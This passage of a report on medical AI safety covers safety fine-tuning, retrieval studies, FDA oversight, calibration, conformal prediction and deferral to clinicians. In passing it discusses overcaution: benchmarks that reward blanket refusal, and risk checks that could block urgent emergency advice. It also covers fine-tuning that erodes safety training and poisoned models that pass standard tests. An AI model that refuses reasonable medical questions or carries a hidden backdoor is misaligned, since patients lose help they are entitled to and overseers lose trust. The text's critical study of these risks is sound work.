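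A more recent project used clinicians' judgements on a much larger scale. *SafeMed-R1* (Ding, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese medical model built on Qwen3-32B, an openly available model from Alibaba. The team started with 362,130 exam-style questions, each with an answer and an explanation. Over two months, 160 physicians scored the explanations from 0 to 2 on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and corrected faulty ones. The team kept 311,088 items, along with a record of the scores and edits. An auditor can use this record to find out who approved the material behind a type of answer, but not why the model gave a particular answer.

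The team first trained the model to imitate the approved explanations, together with examples about safety and ethics. They then gave it about 10,000 adversarial requests. For each request, the model wrote several answers, and a separate reward model scored them against criteria drawn from medical ethics. In its standard form, this method compares each score *r<sub>i</sub>* with the group's average *r̄* and divides by the standard deviation *s*:

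$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{s}$$

Training makes answers with a positive *A<sub>i</sub>* more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. If every answer to a request is equally dangerous, all the scores are the same and the model learns nothing from that request.

| | Qwen3-32B | After imitating examples | SafeMed-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical exams, average accuracy | 77.7% | 78.3% | 79.6% |
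| MedSafety (higher is better) | 65.3 | 78.7 | 81.3 |
| MedEthics (higher is better) | 64.7 | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| MedSafetyBench (lower is better) | 1.33 | 1.18 | 1.10 |

Most of the improvement in safety came from imitating examples, and exam results did not get worse. The large gains on MedSafety and MedEthics should be read with some caution, because the team's own training data covered the same nine areas of safety and eleven areas of ethics as the tests. MedSafetyBench is a more independent measure, but the gain there was smaller and three AI models scored it. Ding and colleagues also report 3% to 5% fewer unsafe outputs, but they don't explain how they got that figure from these scores.

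The clinicians' review may have been less thorough than its size suggests. At least two clinicians approved every item, an average of nearly 3,900 approvals per physician, or about 65 a day with no days off. Nearly half of the physicians were in their first or second year of residency. The reviewers gave about 94% of explanations the same middle score for reasoning and for completeness, so those scores barely distinguished good explanations from mediocre ones.

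Safety training can make a model less likely to help with a dangerous request or overlook a drug interaction. Anyone who builds on the model also inherits its developer's decisions about when it should refuse. MedSafetyBench measures compliance with harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Builders therefore have to test separately for harmful omissions.

### Medical adaptation

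Further training, or fine-tuning, can teach a model medical terms, local guidelines or the format of a hospital's reports. It can also weaken the effects of earlier safety training, because it changes the same parameters. If the new examples contain only ordinary medical questions, fine-tuning doesn't reward the model for continuing to refuse dangerous requests.

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Xiangyu Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two models on a public set of ordinary instructions and then gave them harmful requests. The share of harmful responses rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for a small version of Meta's Llama 2. Both models are old, so the size of the effect may differ in current ones, but a builder has no reason to assume that it has disappeared.

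Builders can mix safety examples into the medical ones and minimise a combined loss:

$$L = L_{medical} + \lambda L_{safety}$$

A larger *λ* puts more weight on safe responses. The model may lose its safety training if *λ* is too small, or refuse reasonable questions if it is too large. Qi and colleagues found that mixing in safety examples helped but did not fully restore the original behaviour.

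Several of the medical models in Han's study came from versions of Llama that had never had safety training, so fine-tuning could not have removed it. Builders should find out which version of a model they are starting from and repeat the safety tests after each round of fine-tuning, because the developer's published results describe the model before those changes.

### Retrieving clinical sources

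A builder can also give the model access to a chosen collection of documents, such as a hospital's guidelines. In *retrieval-augmented generation*, a search program finds relevant passages in the collection and adds them to the question. The builder can replace an outdated guideline without retraining the model. But the search may return the wrong passage, or the model may misinterpret the passage it receives.

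*Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, May 2026) reports SaFE-Scale, a study from Germany of how much such sources help. The researchers gave 200 multiple-choice radiology questions to 34 models that hospitals can run on their own computers. Each model answered every question under six conditions, which produced 40,800 answers.

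A radiologist had marked in advance which answer options could plausibly lead to meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. A wrong answer counted as a high-risk error if it was one of these options. The researchers also repeated questions to measure how consistently a model chose the same option. *Dangerous overconfidence* meant making a high-risk error with high consistency.

| Condition | What the model received | Accuracy | High-risk errors | Dangerous overconfidence |
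|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sources | Question and options only | 73.5% | 12.0% | 8.0% |
| Clean evidence | A short explanation supporting the correct answer | 94.1% | 2.6% | 1.6% |
| Conflicting evidence | The same explanation plus a distracting sentence | 92.5% | 3.5% | 2.3% |
| Standard retrieval | Results of one search of Radiopaedia, an online reference work | 76.0% | 9.6% | 5.7% |
| Agentic retrieval | A report from several rounds of searching and reasoning | 78.1% | 10.3% | 8.0% |
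| Maximum context | As much retrieved text as the model could take | 74.0% | 10.6% | 6.0% |

Explanations written by a radiologist who already knew the answers cut high-risk errors by more than three-quarters. A hospital could not provide such clean evidence, and Wind and colleagues treat the result as an upper limit on what good sources could achieve. The retrieval methods were much less effective. Standard retrieval removed a fifth of the high-risk errors, while filling the model's input with as much text as possible removed about an eighth and made answers take 50% longer.

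Agentic retrieval was the most accurate method that a hospital could use, but dangerous overconfidence remained at the same level as with no sources. It increased in 18 models and decreased in 14. The 0.7-percentage-point difference in high-risk errors between standard and agentic retrieval is less informative because it amounts to only one or two questions out of 200.

Extra computation did not help much either. The researchers had eight models answer each question repeatedly, usually 20 times, and took the most common answer. No average result changed by more than one percentage point. They also let groups of three models vote. The groups generally did better than the average model but not better than their best member. With standard retrieval, a group of large models from Meta, Mistral and DeepSeek was wrong on 13% of the questions, and on 9% of the questions all three models chose the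 same wrong option. A doctor who trusted unanimous answers would have accepted about two-thirds of the group's mistakes.

That result limits Wu and colleagues' finding that models from different companies make better teams, although the models in that study reviewed one another's advice instead of voting. Without sources, more than half of the 34 models made high-risk errors on each of 15 questions, and 33 made them on one of those questions.

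Wind and colleagues conclude that safety does not improve with accuracy and depends more on how a hospital deploys a model than on the model itself. Their figures only partly support this. High-risk errors made up 40% to 47% of wrong answers in every condition, so they fell roughly in line with errors overall. The results on overconfidence support their view better, since dangerously overconfident answers rose from 24% of wrong answers with standard retrieval to 37% with agentic retrieval.

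Conditions explained 45% of the variation in high-risk errors, compared with 8% for model families, but two of the six conditions nearly gave the model the answer. Average accuracy varied by less than five percentage points among the other four. It differed by about 18 points between model families when they had no sources, so a hospital's choice of model still matters a great deal.

The study used only text-based multiple-choice questions about radiology, so its error rates do not apply to reading scans or writing reports. The labels are also uncertain. A second, less experienced radiologist agreed with the first on only 59.8% of the high-risk labels. Comparisons between conditions are more reliable than the absolute rates, because every condition used the same labels. A builder should test retrieval on its own cases and count dangerous errors separately, since a gain in accuracy may not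 remove the most confident errors.

### Checks in the product

Builders can also check an answer before anyone sees it, using dose limits, knowledge graphs or other language models as reviewers. In *Improving the Safety and Trustworthiness of Medical AI via Multi-Agent Evaluation Loops*, Ghafoor, Islam and colleagues (2026) had one model answer 900 requests from MedSafetyBench while two others graded each answer for ethics and risk. The first model revised any answer that failed, for up to five rounds. They report that 92% of DeepSeek R1's risky answers dropped to an acceptable level of risk.

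This is weak evidence of safety because the same two models suggested changes and graded the results, which no clinician checked. The published counts also conflict. One table lists all 900 of DeepSeek's answers as passing within five rounds, but it also reports 52 failures.

The risk scale itself could cause harm because it gives the highest risk level to any answer that addresses a life-threatening emergency, whether or not the advice is right. An answer that tells someone with signs of a stroke to call an ambulance could therefore fail the check, while a vague answer could pass. That may not matter much for requests to do something unethical, but in a symptom checker it could block the urgent advice that the builder should make sure patients get.

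A builder can instead limit what the language model decides. UpDoc, which follows up with patients between visits, received FDA clearance in December 2025. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes it as a conversational system that contains a fixed protocol. If the protocol determines the treatment, a poisoned model can't change the rules, although it could still record a patient's answer incorrectly. A US health department spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, so officials may not count UpDoc as such a device.

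### Testing the base model and the product

Because each layer can change how a model behaves, developers and builders have to test different things. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (Montgomery-Taylor, Subramaniam et al., November 2026), written mostly by Google employees, separates evaluation of the base model from evaluation of the product and adds a third phase for monitoring after release.

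Base-model tests measure a model's general abilities and safety before anyone builds it into an application. They cover consumer health questions, requests for missing information and high-risk situations, among other things. Product tests depend on how the model will be used. The team starts with a "critical user journey", which describes who will use the product, what they want and the steps they will take. For a tool that drafts discharge summaries, the main concern is a false or missing fact, such as an allergy that the summary leaves out. For a symptom checker, it is a missed warning sign that should have sent the user to hospital. The same base model could do well in one product and badly in the other.

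In every phase, Google's approach combines tests with fixed answers, AI models that grade free-text answers, and review by human experts. Montgomery-Taylor and colleagues prefer graders from a different model family than the system being tested. SaFE-Scale suggests this is not enough, since models from different families often chose the same wrong answer. Human experts still need to check the graders, as the paper recommends.

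The paper's approach is for clinical and development teams to set pass marks for each product according to its risks. This is sensible because a model developer cannot test every use in advance, but it works best when one company controls both the foundation model and the product. If Google's product team finds a fault in a Google model, it can ask colleagues to fix it. A product team at another company may only be able to work around the fault, and other companies using the model may never hear about it.

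### Who is responsible for a finished device

In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate medical devices that use generative AI. Its discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, sets no new requirements. According to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the device maker would have to evaluate the finished device and provide more evidence if the device acts more independently or could do more harm.

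The device maker is the only company that knows the intended patients, the instructions given to the model, the sources it consults and the checks on its output. A developer whose model runs in thousands of products could not assess all of these for each one. But Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) notes that the device maker may lack information about the model's training, known limitations and updates, and that the model can affect when the device refuses to answer.

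Hospitals and doctors do not want to make up for that lack of information. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing hospitals and doctors have asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for safety and performance. This would spare clinicians from evaluating software they did not build, but it leaves open how device makers and model developers should share the work.

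A reasonable division of responsibility would follow what each company controls. The developer would document its data sources and safety tests, disclose known failures and announce changes. The device maker would analyse the hazards of the intended use, choose a suitable model and test the complete product. The EU AI Act already requires developers of general-purpose models to provide technical documentation to companies that build on them, with some exceptions for open-source models. The FDA paper relies on voluntary disclosure instead.

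Better disclosure would not show device makers what to test for. Lenz (2026) points out in *Regulating a Moving Target* that pass marks should come from design requirements, but that the FDA paper does not discuss how to write those requirements for devices whose outputs vary.

### Master files for foundation models

The FDA suggests extending its existing system of master files. A developer could voluntarily send the agency confidential information about a model, including its architecture, data sources, test results for different patient groups, known failures and commitments about updates. With the developer's permission, a device maker could refer to the file in its own application. Accepting the file would not mean that the FDA had approved the model, and the device maker would still have to show that its product was safe.

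Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer quoted by MedTech Dive, compares the files proposed for AI models to an arrangement in drug regulation. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to reveal its formula to every drug manufacturer, but the FDA needs the formula to assess a drug that uses the capsule.

The files could give the FDA's reviewers information that a device maker cannot obtain. One file could serve many applications, which would save work and help reviewers treat similar products consistently. If a model fails in one device, the FDA could also look up which other devices refer to the same file and contact their makers before more patients are harmed.

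However, the device maker might never see the file's contents. A reviewer might learn that a model often miscalculates doses for children, while the company that is building a children's product and has to design its safeguards doesn't know this. The FDA could ask the company for more tests, but the company might have finished the product by then. Device makers would need access to part of the file to use it in hazard analysis.

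Developers may also have little reason to take part. According to Innolitics, the FDA asks how to make the files useful when developers have "limited incentive to disclose". Device makers could create an incentive by choosing models that have a file, but a small company has little influence over a large developer.

Even an honest file would be incomplete, because developers do not know everything in their training data. A file that relied on standard test results could also make a poisoned model look normal, since Alber's poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on such tests. A description of a language model is a poorer guide to its behaviour than a capsule's formula is to the capsule's. SaFE-Scale found large changes in the same models' error rates when only the accompanying text changed.

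The files are useful for tracing shared faults and deciding what else to test. They would do harm if reviewers accepted them in place of tests on the finished device, or if buyers took a file's existence as a sign of approval. Device makers can act before the FDA decides. Hall Render advises them to review their contracts with model suppliers for audit rights, control over versions, notice of updates and help after an incident.

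## Safety margins, abstention and handing over to a clinician

Any medical product that relies on a learned model will give some wrong answers. Developers can prepare for this by training the model for a harder mix of patients than they expect. They can also have the product abstain when an answer is too doubtful to use, which protects the patient only if someone else then takes the case.

### Training for the worst plausible population

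Engineers design a bridge to carry more than the expected load. For a learned model, the equivalent of a heavier load is a group of patients who are harder to predict than those in the training data. The table uses invented numbers to show the average harm per patient from two models' errors.

| | Younger patients | Older patients | Average if 10% are older | Average if 50% are older |
|---|---|---|---|---|
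| Model A | 1 | 6 | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Model B | 1.8 | 3 | 1.92 | 2.4 |

If 10% of the patients in the training data are older, ordinary training favours model A for its lower average, although model B would do much better at a hospital where half the patients are older. To guard against such a change, developers can minimise the highest average cost that any mix of the groups could produce:

$$\min_h \max_{\lambda} \sum_g \lambda_g R_g(h)$$

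Here *R<sub>g</sub>(h)* is the average loss from model *h*'s errors in group *g*, and *λ<sub>g</sub>* is that group's share of the patients. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) explains that the worst mix of patients consists entirely of one group, so the method minimises the average loss in whichever group has the highest. This favours model B, whose highest group loss is 3 rather than 6.

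Some groups are hard to predict for any model. If no model could get below 8 for a third group, training would have no reason to keep the other groups' costs below 8. Varshney and Alemzadeh give a version that avoids this by comparing the model with the best one possible for each plausible population *θ*:

$$\min_h \max_\theta \left[ R(h,\theta) - R^*(\theta) \right]$$

*R\*(θ)* is the lowest cost that any model could achieve if developers knew the population. They usually don't, so they have to estimate it.

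Evidence from medicine is mixed. Johnny, Guda and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification*, trained a model to sort chest scans into four classes. Only five training scans came from women with squamous cell lung cancer. For that group, a standard weighted loss gave an F1 score of 0.25, and worst-group training raised it to 0.64. But 0.64 was the best result from five strengths of a penalty meant to stop training from concentrating on one group, and the lowest was 0.32. In the published formulas, the penalty does not affect updates to the group weights or the model, so much of the variation may be chance.

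In a larger study, *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tested worst-group training and other methods on five tasks, such as predicting death in hospital, using hospital records from more than 260,000 patients. With few exceptions, none of these methods did better than ordinary training for each group of patients. The researchers conclude that developers may need more data, or less noisy data, to improve predictions for a group.

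Worst-group training also covers only the groups that developers have named. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) shows that this training does not directly control errors in a group they left out, and can cause more of those errors than ordinary training does.

Varshney and Alemzadeh suggest a different margin, which caps how much worse one group may fare than another. They adapt the four-fifths rule from research on discrimination:

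$$\frac{R_{protected}}{R_{others}} \le \frac{5}{4}$$

If older patients are the protected group, both models in the table break the cap, with ratios of 6 and 1.67. Developers could bring model B within the cap by making it worse for younger patients, raising their figure from 1.8 to 2.4, but this would help nobody. Pfohl and colleagues warn that forcing groups to be equal often improves predictions for no group and can worsen them for all. The cap is therefore more useful as a release test, with developers collecting better data on the worse-off group when a model fails.

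### Clearing or referring a patient

Even a model with a good margin cannot classify some patients with enough certainty. How much certainty is enough depends on how serious each kind of mistake is.

Suppose a missed disease costs 100 and a referral to a clinician costs 2, in units that combine harm to patients with staff time. If the probability of disease is *p*, clearing the patient costs 100*p* on average and referring the patient costs 2. The system should clear the patient only if

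$$100p < 2, \quad \text{or} \quad p < 0.02$$

In general, the threshold is the loss from a referral divided by the loss from a missed case. The next table applies the rule to 10,000 imaginary patients.

| Probability of disease | Patients | Patients with the disease | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7,000 | 7 | Clear |
| 1% | 2,000 | 20 | Clear |
| 3% | 800 | 24 | Refer |
| 20% | 200 | 40 | Refer |

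The 1,000 referrals cost 2,000 and the 27 missed cases cost 2,700, for a total of 4,700. Referring the 1% group as well would raise the total to 6,700, and clearing the 3% group would raise it to 5,500.

This calculation assumes that the clinician finds every case. If clinicians miss a share *m* of the disease in referred patients, a referral costs 2 + 100*mp*, and the threshold becomes

$$p = \frac{2}{100(1-m)}$$

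With *m* at 20%, the threshold rises to 2.5%, because a referral now does the patient less good.

Some systems could also start treatment without a clinician. If unnecessary treatment adds a loss of 20 and necessary treatment adds none, the system should treat only when the expected loss, 20(1 − *p*), is less than the loss of 2 from referral, so *p* must be above 90%. It would refer everyone with a probability between 2% and 90%.

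### Calibration

The rule works only if the probabilities are right. A model is *calibrated* if about 1% of the patients it scores at 1% have the disease, and likewise for every other score. Suppose that 5% of the patients scored at 1% have the disease. The software would still clear them, because it calculates an average cost of 1 per patient for clearing and 2 for referral. The true average cost of clearing is 5, so clearing the 2,000 patients in that row of the table would cost 10,000, while referring them would cost 4,000.

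An AUROC cannot reveal this fault because it depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dividing every score by five leaves the ranking unchanged but moves many sick patients below the 2% threshold.

Developers can correct the scores by comparing them with patients' outcomes, but they need enough patients with scores near the threshold. If five of 530 patients with a score of 1% turn out to be ill, the developers can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 2%.

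They also need to check each group separately. Pfohl and colleagues trained a model to predict death in hospital, and its average calibration error was 0.27 percentage points. Among patients aged 18 to 29, the error was 0.63 points, almost as large as the group's 0.69% death rate.

### Conformal prediction

A system that uses *conformal prediction* gives a set of diagnoses instead of one. The set should include the correct diagnosis with a chosen frequency, such as 95%, and this guarantee holds even when the model's probabilities are badly calibrated.

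In the split version, developers set aside cases that the model did not learn from, say 999 patients with known diagnoses. They give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis, so a high score means the model did badly. They then sort the scores from smallest to largest and calculate which one to use as the threshold:

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil = \lceil 1000 \times 0.95 \rceil = 950$$

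The brackets mean rounding up, *n* is the number of cases, and *α* is the permitted share of failures, here 5%. The threshold is the 950th smallest score. If it is 0.9, the system lists every diagnosis with a probability of at least 10%. For a patient with probabilities of 62% for pneumonia, 33% for heart failure and 5% for chronic lung disease, it would list the first two.

The guarantee holds if the next patient comes from the same population as the other 999. That patient's score is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when ranked with theirs. In 950 of those places the score is no higher than the threshold, so the set includes the correct diagnosis at least 95% of the time.

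The assumption, which statisticians call *exchangeability*, is that swapping the new patient with any earlier one would not change the probabilities. It can easily fail at a new hospital. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, trained a model to find tumours in tissue images from three clinics. The guarantee failed on images from two other clinics and held again after they recalibrated the system on 1,000 of those images. It also failed when they changed the proportion of images that showed tumours.

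The 95% is an average over all patients. If the set is always right for 95% of patients and never right for the other 5%, the average is still

$$0.95 \times 100\% + 0.05 \times 0\% = 95\%$$

Zhong, Wang and colleagues (2026) show in *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* that, with plenty of calibration data, a group that makes up a share *π* of the population can fall short of the target by at most *α*(1 − *π*)/*π*. At *α* = 0.05, this limit is 5 percentage points for half the population, 20 for a fifth, and 95 for a twentieth, which leaves the smallest group with no guaranteed protection.

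Real shortfalls are usually smaller, but they can affect the patients at greatest risk. Mehrtens and colleagues found that sets of possible diagnoses for skin images included the correct one too rarely for melanoma and more often than necessary for harmless moles. Zhong and colleagues forecast how markers of Alzheimer's disease would change over up to four years. In 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, forecasting model and target, the ranges from a standard method contained the true value too rarely. That count appears to include cases where the method that fell short was calibrating each group separately. In one set of results, calibrating on everyone together came within a percentage point of the 95% target, or exceeded it, for eight of nine groups, but reached only 87.5% for people with more severe dementia.

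As a remedy, calibrating each group separately requires at least 19 patients per group for a 95% coverage target. With nine patients, using the highest score as the cutoff gives only 90% coverage (9/10). For people with two copies of a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's, separate calibration reduced coverage from 96% to 58%.

Conformal prediction is least useful for yes-or-no questions, where the only informative sets are "disease" and "no disease". Mehrtens and colleagues point out that a system could meet a 90% target by listing both answers for 90% of patients and giving a single wrong answer for the rest. Developers who want the system to answer only when it is likely to be right should choose a confidence threshold and measure accuracy directly on the cases above it. This approach also assumes that future patients resemble those in the test data.

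### Inputs unlike the training data

A model can be most confident where it has the least evidence. Suppose a simple model learned from patients whose result on some blood test ranged from 5 to 15, and it calculates the probability of disease as

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(x-10)}}$$

The model's predicted probability is 50% at a result of 10 and 99.3% at 15. At 40 it differs from certainty by less than one in a trillion, even though no patient in the training data had a result anywhere near 40. A result that high could be a typing error or a sign of a different illness.

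Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that a model's confidence usually reflects how far a case is from the decision boundary, the line between one answer and the other. That distance is informative only where there are many training cases on both sides, because elsewhere the boundary's position depends mostly on the mathematical form of the model. They recommend that a person examine every case with a rare combination of features, however confident the model is.

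Image classifiers have a similar problem, since they typically divide 100% among the diagnoses they learned and give an unknown disease one of the known labels. Mohseni, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Taxonomy of Machine Learning Safety*, therefore treat the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a safety measure of its own. One common method calculates a distance *d(x)* between the new case and the training cases, using features that the network extracts. The system then clears a patient only if two conditions hold:

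$$p(x) < 0.02 \quad \text{and} \quad d(x) \le \tau$$

Developers might set the limit *τ* so that 1% of ordinary cases exceed it. If ten of 10,000 patients are unfamiliar cases and the detector catches nine, it will also flag about 100 ordinary patients. The 109 referrals cost 2 each, or 218 in total, so the detector is worthwhile if it prevents three missed diseases.

The National Academies warned that a new disease may look like a known one in the features the network learned, so a detector that relies on those features may miss it. Simple checks on camera type, patient age and image sharpness don't depend on the network and can catch some of what the detector misses.

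### Learning when to defer

A fixed threshold does not account for which cases clinicians read well. In 2023 Google DeepMind and Google Research published CoDoC, a system that learns this from past cases. It needs an AI model's score, a clinician's reading and the true diagnosis for each case, and typically a few hundred cases are enough (Dvijotham and Cemgil, 2023, *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*). From these it estimates whether the AI or the clinician is more accurate at each score. It then accepts the AI's answer when the score is very low or very high and sends the cases in between to a clinician.

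On a large set of British mammograms, CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% without missing more cancers. In simulations, it left clinicians with two-thirds fewer cases to read. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the work purely theoretical, because it used historical records and no clinician worked with the system. CoDoC uses only the score, not the image, so it would accept an extreme score even for an unfamiliar image.

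A later study, *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026), tested deferral using radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays, made both with and without AI help. The readings covered 14 possible findings, such as an enlarged heart. The AI alone was right on 92.0% of findings, radiologists alone on 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help on 92.3%. A system that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist also reached 92.0%. When the system could also choose a radiologist with AI help, it sent 38.2% of decisions to a radiologist and accuracy rose to 97.5%.

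This is a large gain, but it would save less work than it appears to. The system did equally well when given only the name of the finding, so it could choose a reader for each type of finding without considering the patient. On that basis, 38.2% is about five of the 14 findings on every X-ray, and a radiologist would still have to open every image. At 97.5% accuracy per finding, about 30% of X-ray reports would contain at least one error if errors were independent. Sun and colleagues also combined the opinions of several radiologists into one, so the results do not show how well the method would work with a single doctor on duty.

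### Abstention by language models

A language model can reply that it lacks the information to answer, but models have often failed to do so. In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) removed necessary details from multiple-choice medical questions and added an option to abstain. Human reviewers judged that abstaining was right for 77.55% of the altered questions they examined. The models abstained in only 13.16% of those cases. When the models abstained, the reviewers agreed 71.43% of the time.

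Machcha and colleagues take the last figure as a sign that models rarely abstain without reason. But a system that abstained on every question would have been right to do so 77.55% of the time, so the models' choices were no better than chance. The evidence is also thin, because all three percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and seven abstentions, five of them correct.

Larger models, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning made little difference. Offering an explicit option to abstain affected the models' uncertainty more than removing information from the question did. The models included GPT-4.1, which is now old, and newer ones may do better. A developer could instead ask the same question several times and abstain when the answers vary, but Wind and colleagues found that models can make the same dangerous error repeatedly.

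In an emergency, a system can also defer by waiting for more information. *DoC* (2026) describes a model that follows a conversation between an ambulance crew and a patient and, at each point, either gives a diagnosis or waits. On 60 test conversations, the model was more accurate than a clinician after 30% of each conversation (70.0% against 61.7%) but less accurate at the end (80.0% against 90.0%). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol also did better than the clinician early on, and reached correct diagnoses sooner than DoC.

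The same clinician then reviewed DoC's decisions throughout each conversation and rated them helpful in 35 cases, neutral in 5 and harmful in 20. One person's ratings cannot establish how often DoC causes harm, but they show that final accuracy is an incomplete measure. A wrong diagnosis partway through could lead a crew to give the wrong treatment, even if the system later corrects the diagnosis.

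### The hand-over

Most simulations of deferral assume that clinicians decide deferred cases as they would have without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of real patients with respiratory failure and decided whether to treat each one for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. They saw the AI's predictions, or a notice that "the model defers to you" in place of predictions likely to mislead them. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was wrong or withheld.

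| | Correct treatment decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI prediction withheld | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Withholding the predictions prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed treatments. Clinicians may have taken the notice to mean that the patient did not have the condition, although they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. They may also have concentrated on the conditions the AI did score. The share of missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision-support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference.

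These were online cases, and clinicians may be more careful with real patients. Even so, the result casts doubt on forecasts such as CoDoC's, which use readings from clinicians who received no such notice. It also changes the expected loss from a referral. For a patient with a 10% probability of disease, the earlier formula gives a loss of 5.1 if clinicians miss 31% of cases and 6.2 if they miss 42%.

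A better notice might read "Heart failure was not assessed and has not been ruled out." It should also give the reason for abstaining, because the reason determines who should take the case. A technician can retake a blurred image, a specialist may recognise an unusual disease, and the usual reader can handle a score just above the threshold.

*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (2024) proposes sending guidance with each deferred case. This could save the clinician time, but a wrong suggestion could bring back the automation bias that abstaining was meant to prevent. Sun and colleagues' results suggest showing guidance only for the kinds of finding where it has helped.

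The time available also limits who can take over. Varshney and Alemzadeh note that a person cannot step in when a machine has to react within milliseconds, so the machine can only stop in a reasonable way. In slower settings, a patient's disease may still progress while the case waits, so every referral needs a deadline and a second recipient. The arrangements below are illustrative.

| Reason for hand-over | Who takes over | Deadline | If nobody responds |
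|---|---|---|---|
| X-ray may show a collapsed lung | Radiologist on duty | 10 minutes | Alert the doctor treating the patient |
| Mammogram is hard to classify | The clinic's usual readers | Two days | Send it to another hospital's readers |
| Chatbot cannot judge how urgent a symptom is | Nurse on a telephone line | 5 minutes | Advise the user to go to hospital |
| Insulin pump loses its glucose readings | Patient or carer | At once | Deliver a preset background dose and sound an alarm |

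*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) recommends similar rules for AI agents, with defined roles for the people who can take over and a policy for escalating cases. An agent also has to leave its work so that someone else can continue it. If it stops halfway through arranging a patient's discharge, the nurse needs a list of the orders it has already placed.

At night the right specialist may be at home. Sun and colleagues suggest that a doctor from another specialty could safely decide some cases with AI help, but their study did not test this.

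Even a well-staffed service can fall behind if the software starts referring more cases. Suppose software reads 600 scans a day and refers 15% of them. At five minutes each, the 90 referrals take one radiologist seven and a half hours. If a new scanner raises the referral rate to 20%, the 120 referrals take ten hours. If the radiologist's hours stay the same, the backlog grows by two and a half hours a day, and after ten working days a new case waits behind 25 hours of reading. The hospital should therefore arrange extra readers before it introduces the software, and monitor the age of the oldest unread case.

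### Too many referrals or too few

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* gives figures for this choice. It compares several ways of using AI in a programme where two people normally read each mammogram. When AI checked mammograms in addition to the human readers, it found more cancers, but the workload rose by 6% and the number of women called back for tests by 11.3%. A stricter threshold would have limited those increases to 4% and 9.3%, but one fewer cancer would have been found.

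The study also modelled using AI as the second reader for some mammograms. One version would have cut the workload by 44% and recalls by 5.8%, but missed one cancer that routine screening found. Another would have cut the workload by 37% and recalls by 12.2% without missing any of those cancers. The second looks safer and would spare more women unnecessary tests, although the difference of one missed cancer could easily be due to chance.

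Roy, Sossavi and Molière, in *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, combined the results of many studies and found that using AI to sort mammograms halves radiologists' workload without reducing cancer detection. But using AI to replace the second reader in every case may just move the work to arbitration, where someone has to settle disagreements. Hospitals should count all the readings that people still do, including those done for arbitration.

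Patients disagree about what to accept in return for such savings. In *How should artificial intelligence be used in breast screening?*, some women were content for AI alone to clear very low-risk mammograms if this gave radiologists more time for the difficult ones. Others wanted a person to look at every image, and some would let AI read independently only if it were 100% accurate, so no threshold above zero could satisfy them. The figures of 100 and 2 are therefore a judgement about what matters to patients, and a hospital should ask its patients before choosing its own figures.

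The threshold with the lowest total cost can still leave patients less protected than before. Suppose that without the software, clinicians would examine all 10,000 patients in the earlier table and miss 20% of the 91 cases, or about 18. With the software, they would examine only 1,000 patients. The software would miss 27 cases and the clinicians would miss about 13 of the remaining 64, or about 40 in total. The hospital would save 9,000 examinations but miss about 22 more cases. This could be justified if the clinicians used the time saved to help other patients more, or if the hospital could never have examined everyone. Otherwise, the software would leave patients worse off.

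When there are too few clinicians, raising the threshold is the easiest way to shorten the queue, but more disease is missed. If clinicians could see only 200 of the 10,000 patients, the software would have to clear the 3% group, which would save 1,600 in referrals and cost 2,400 in missed disease. The hospital could therefore reasonably spend up to 800, the difference, on more clinic time to avoid clearing those patients.

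## Human oversight as part of the design

Many medical AI products rely on a clinician to review the output before it affects a patient. This review makes a product safer only if the clinician sees the output in time to change the decision, recognises when the output is wrong and is willing to override it. The clinician must also prevent more errors by catching bad advice than they cause by overruling correct advice. Designers can influence all of these conditions, so they should treat the review as part of the system and test it.

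### What a reviewer adds

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of 1,000 cases, and a clinician who reviews them all catches 60% of the errors. The clinician corrects 30 of the 50 wrong outputs and leaves 20, so the final error rate is 2%. In general it is

$$e(1-c) + (1-e)o$$

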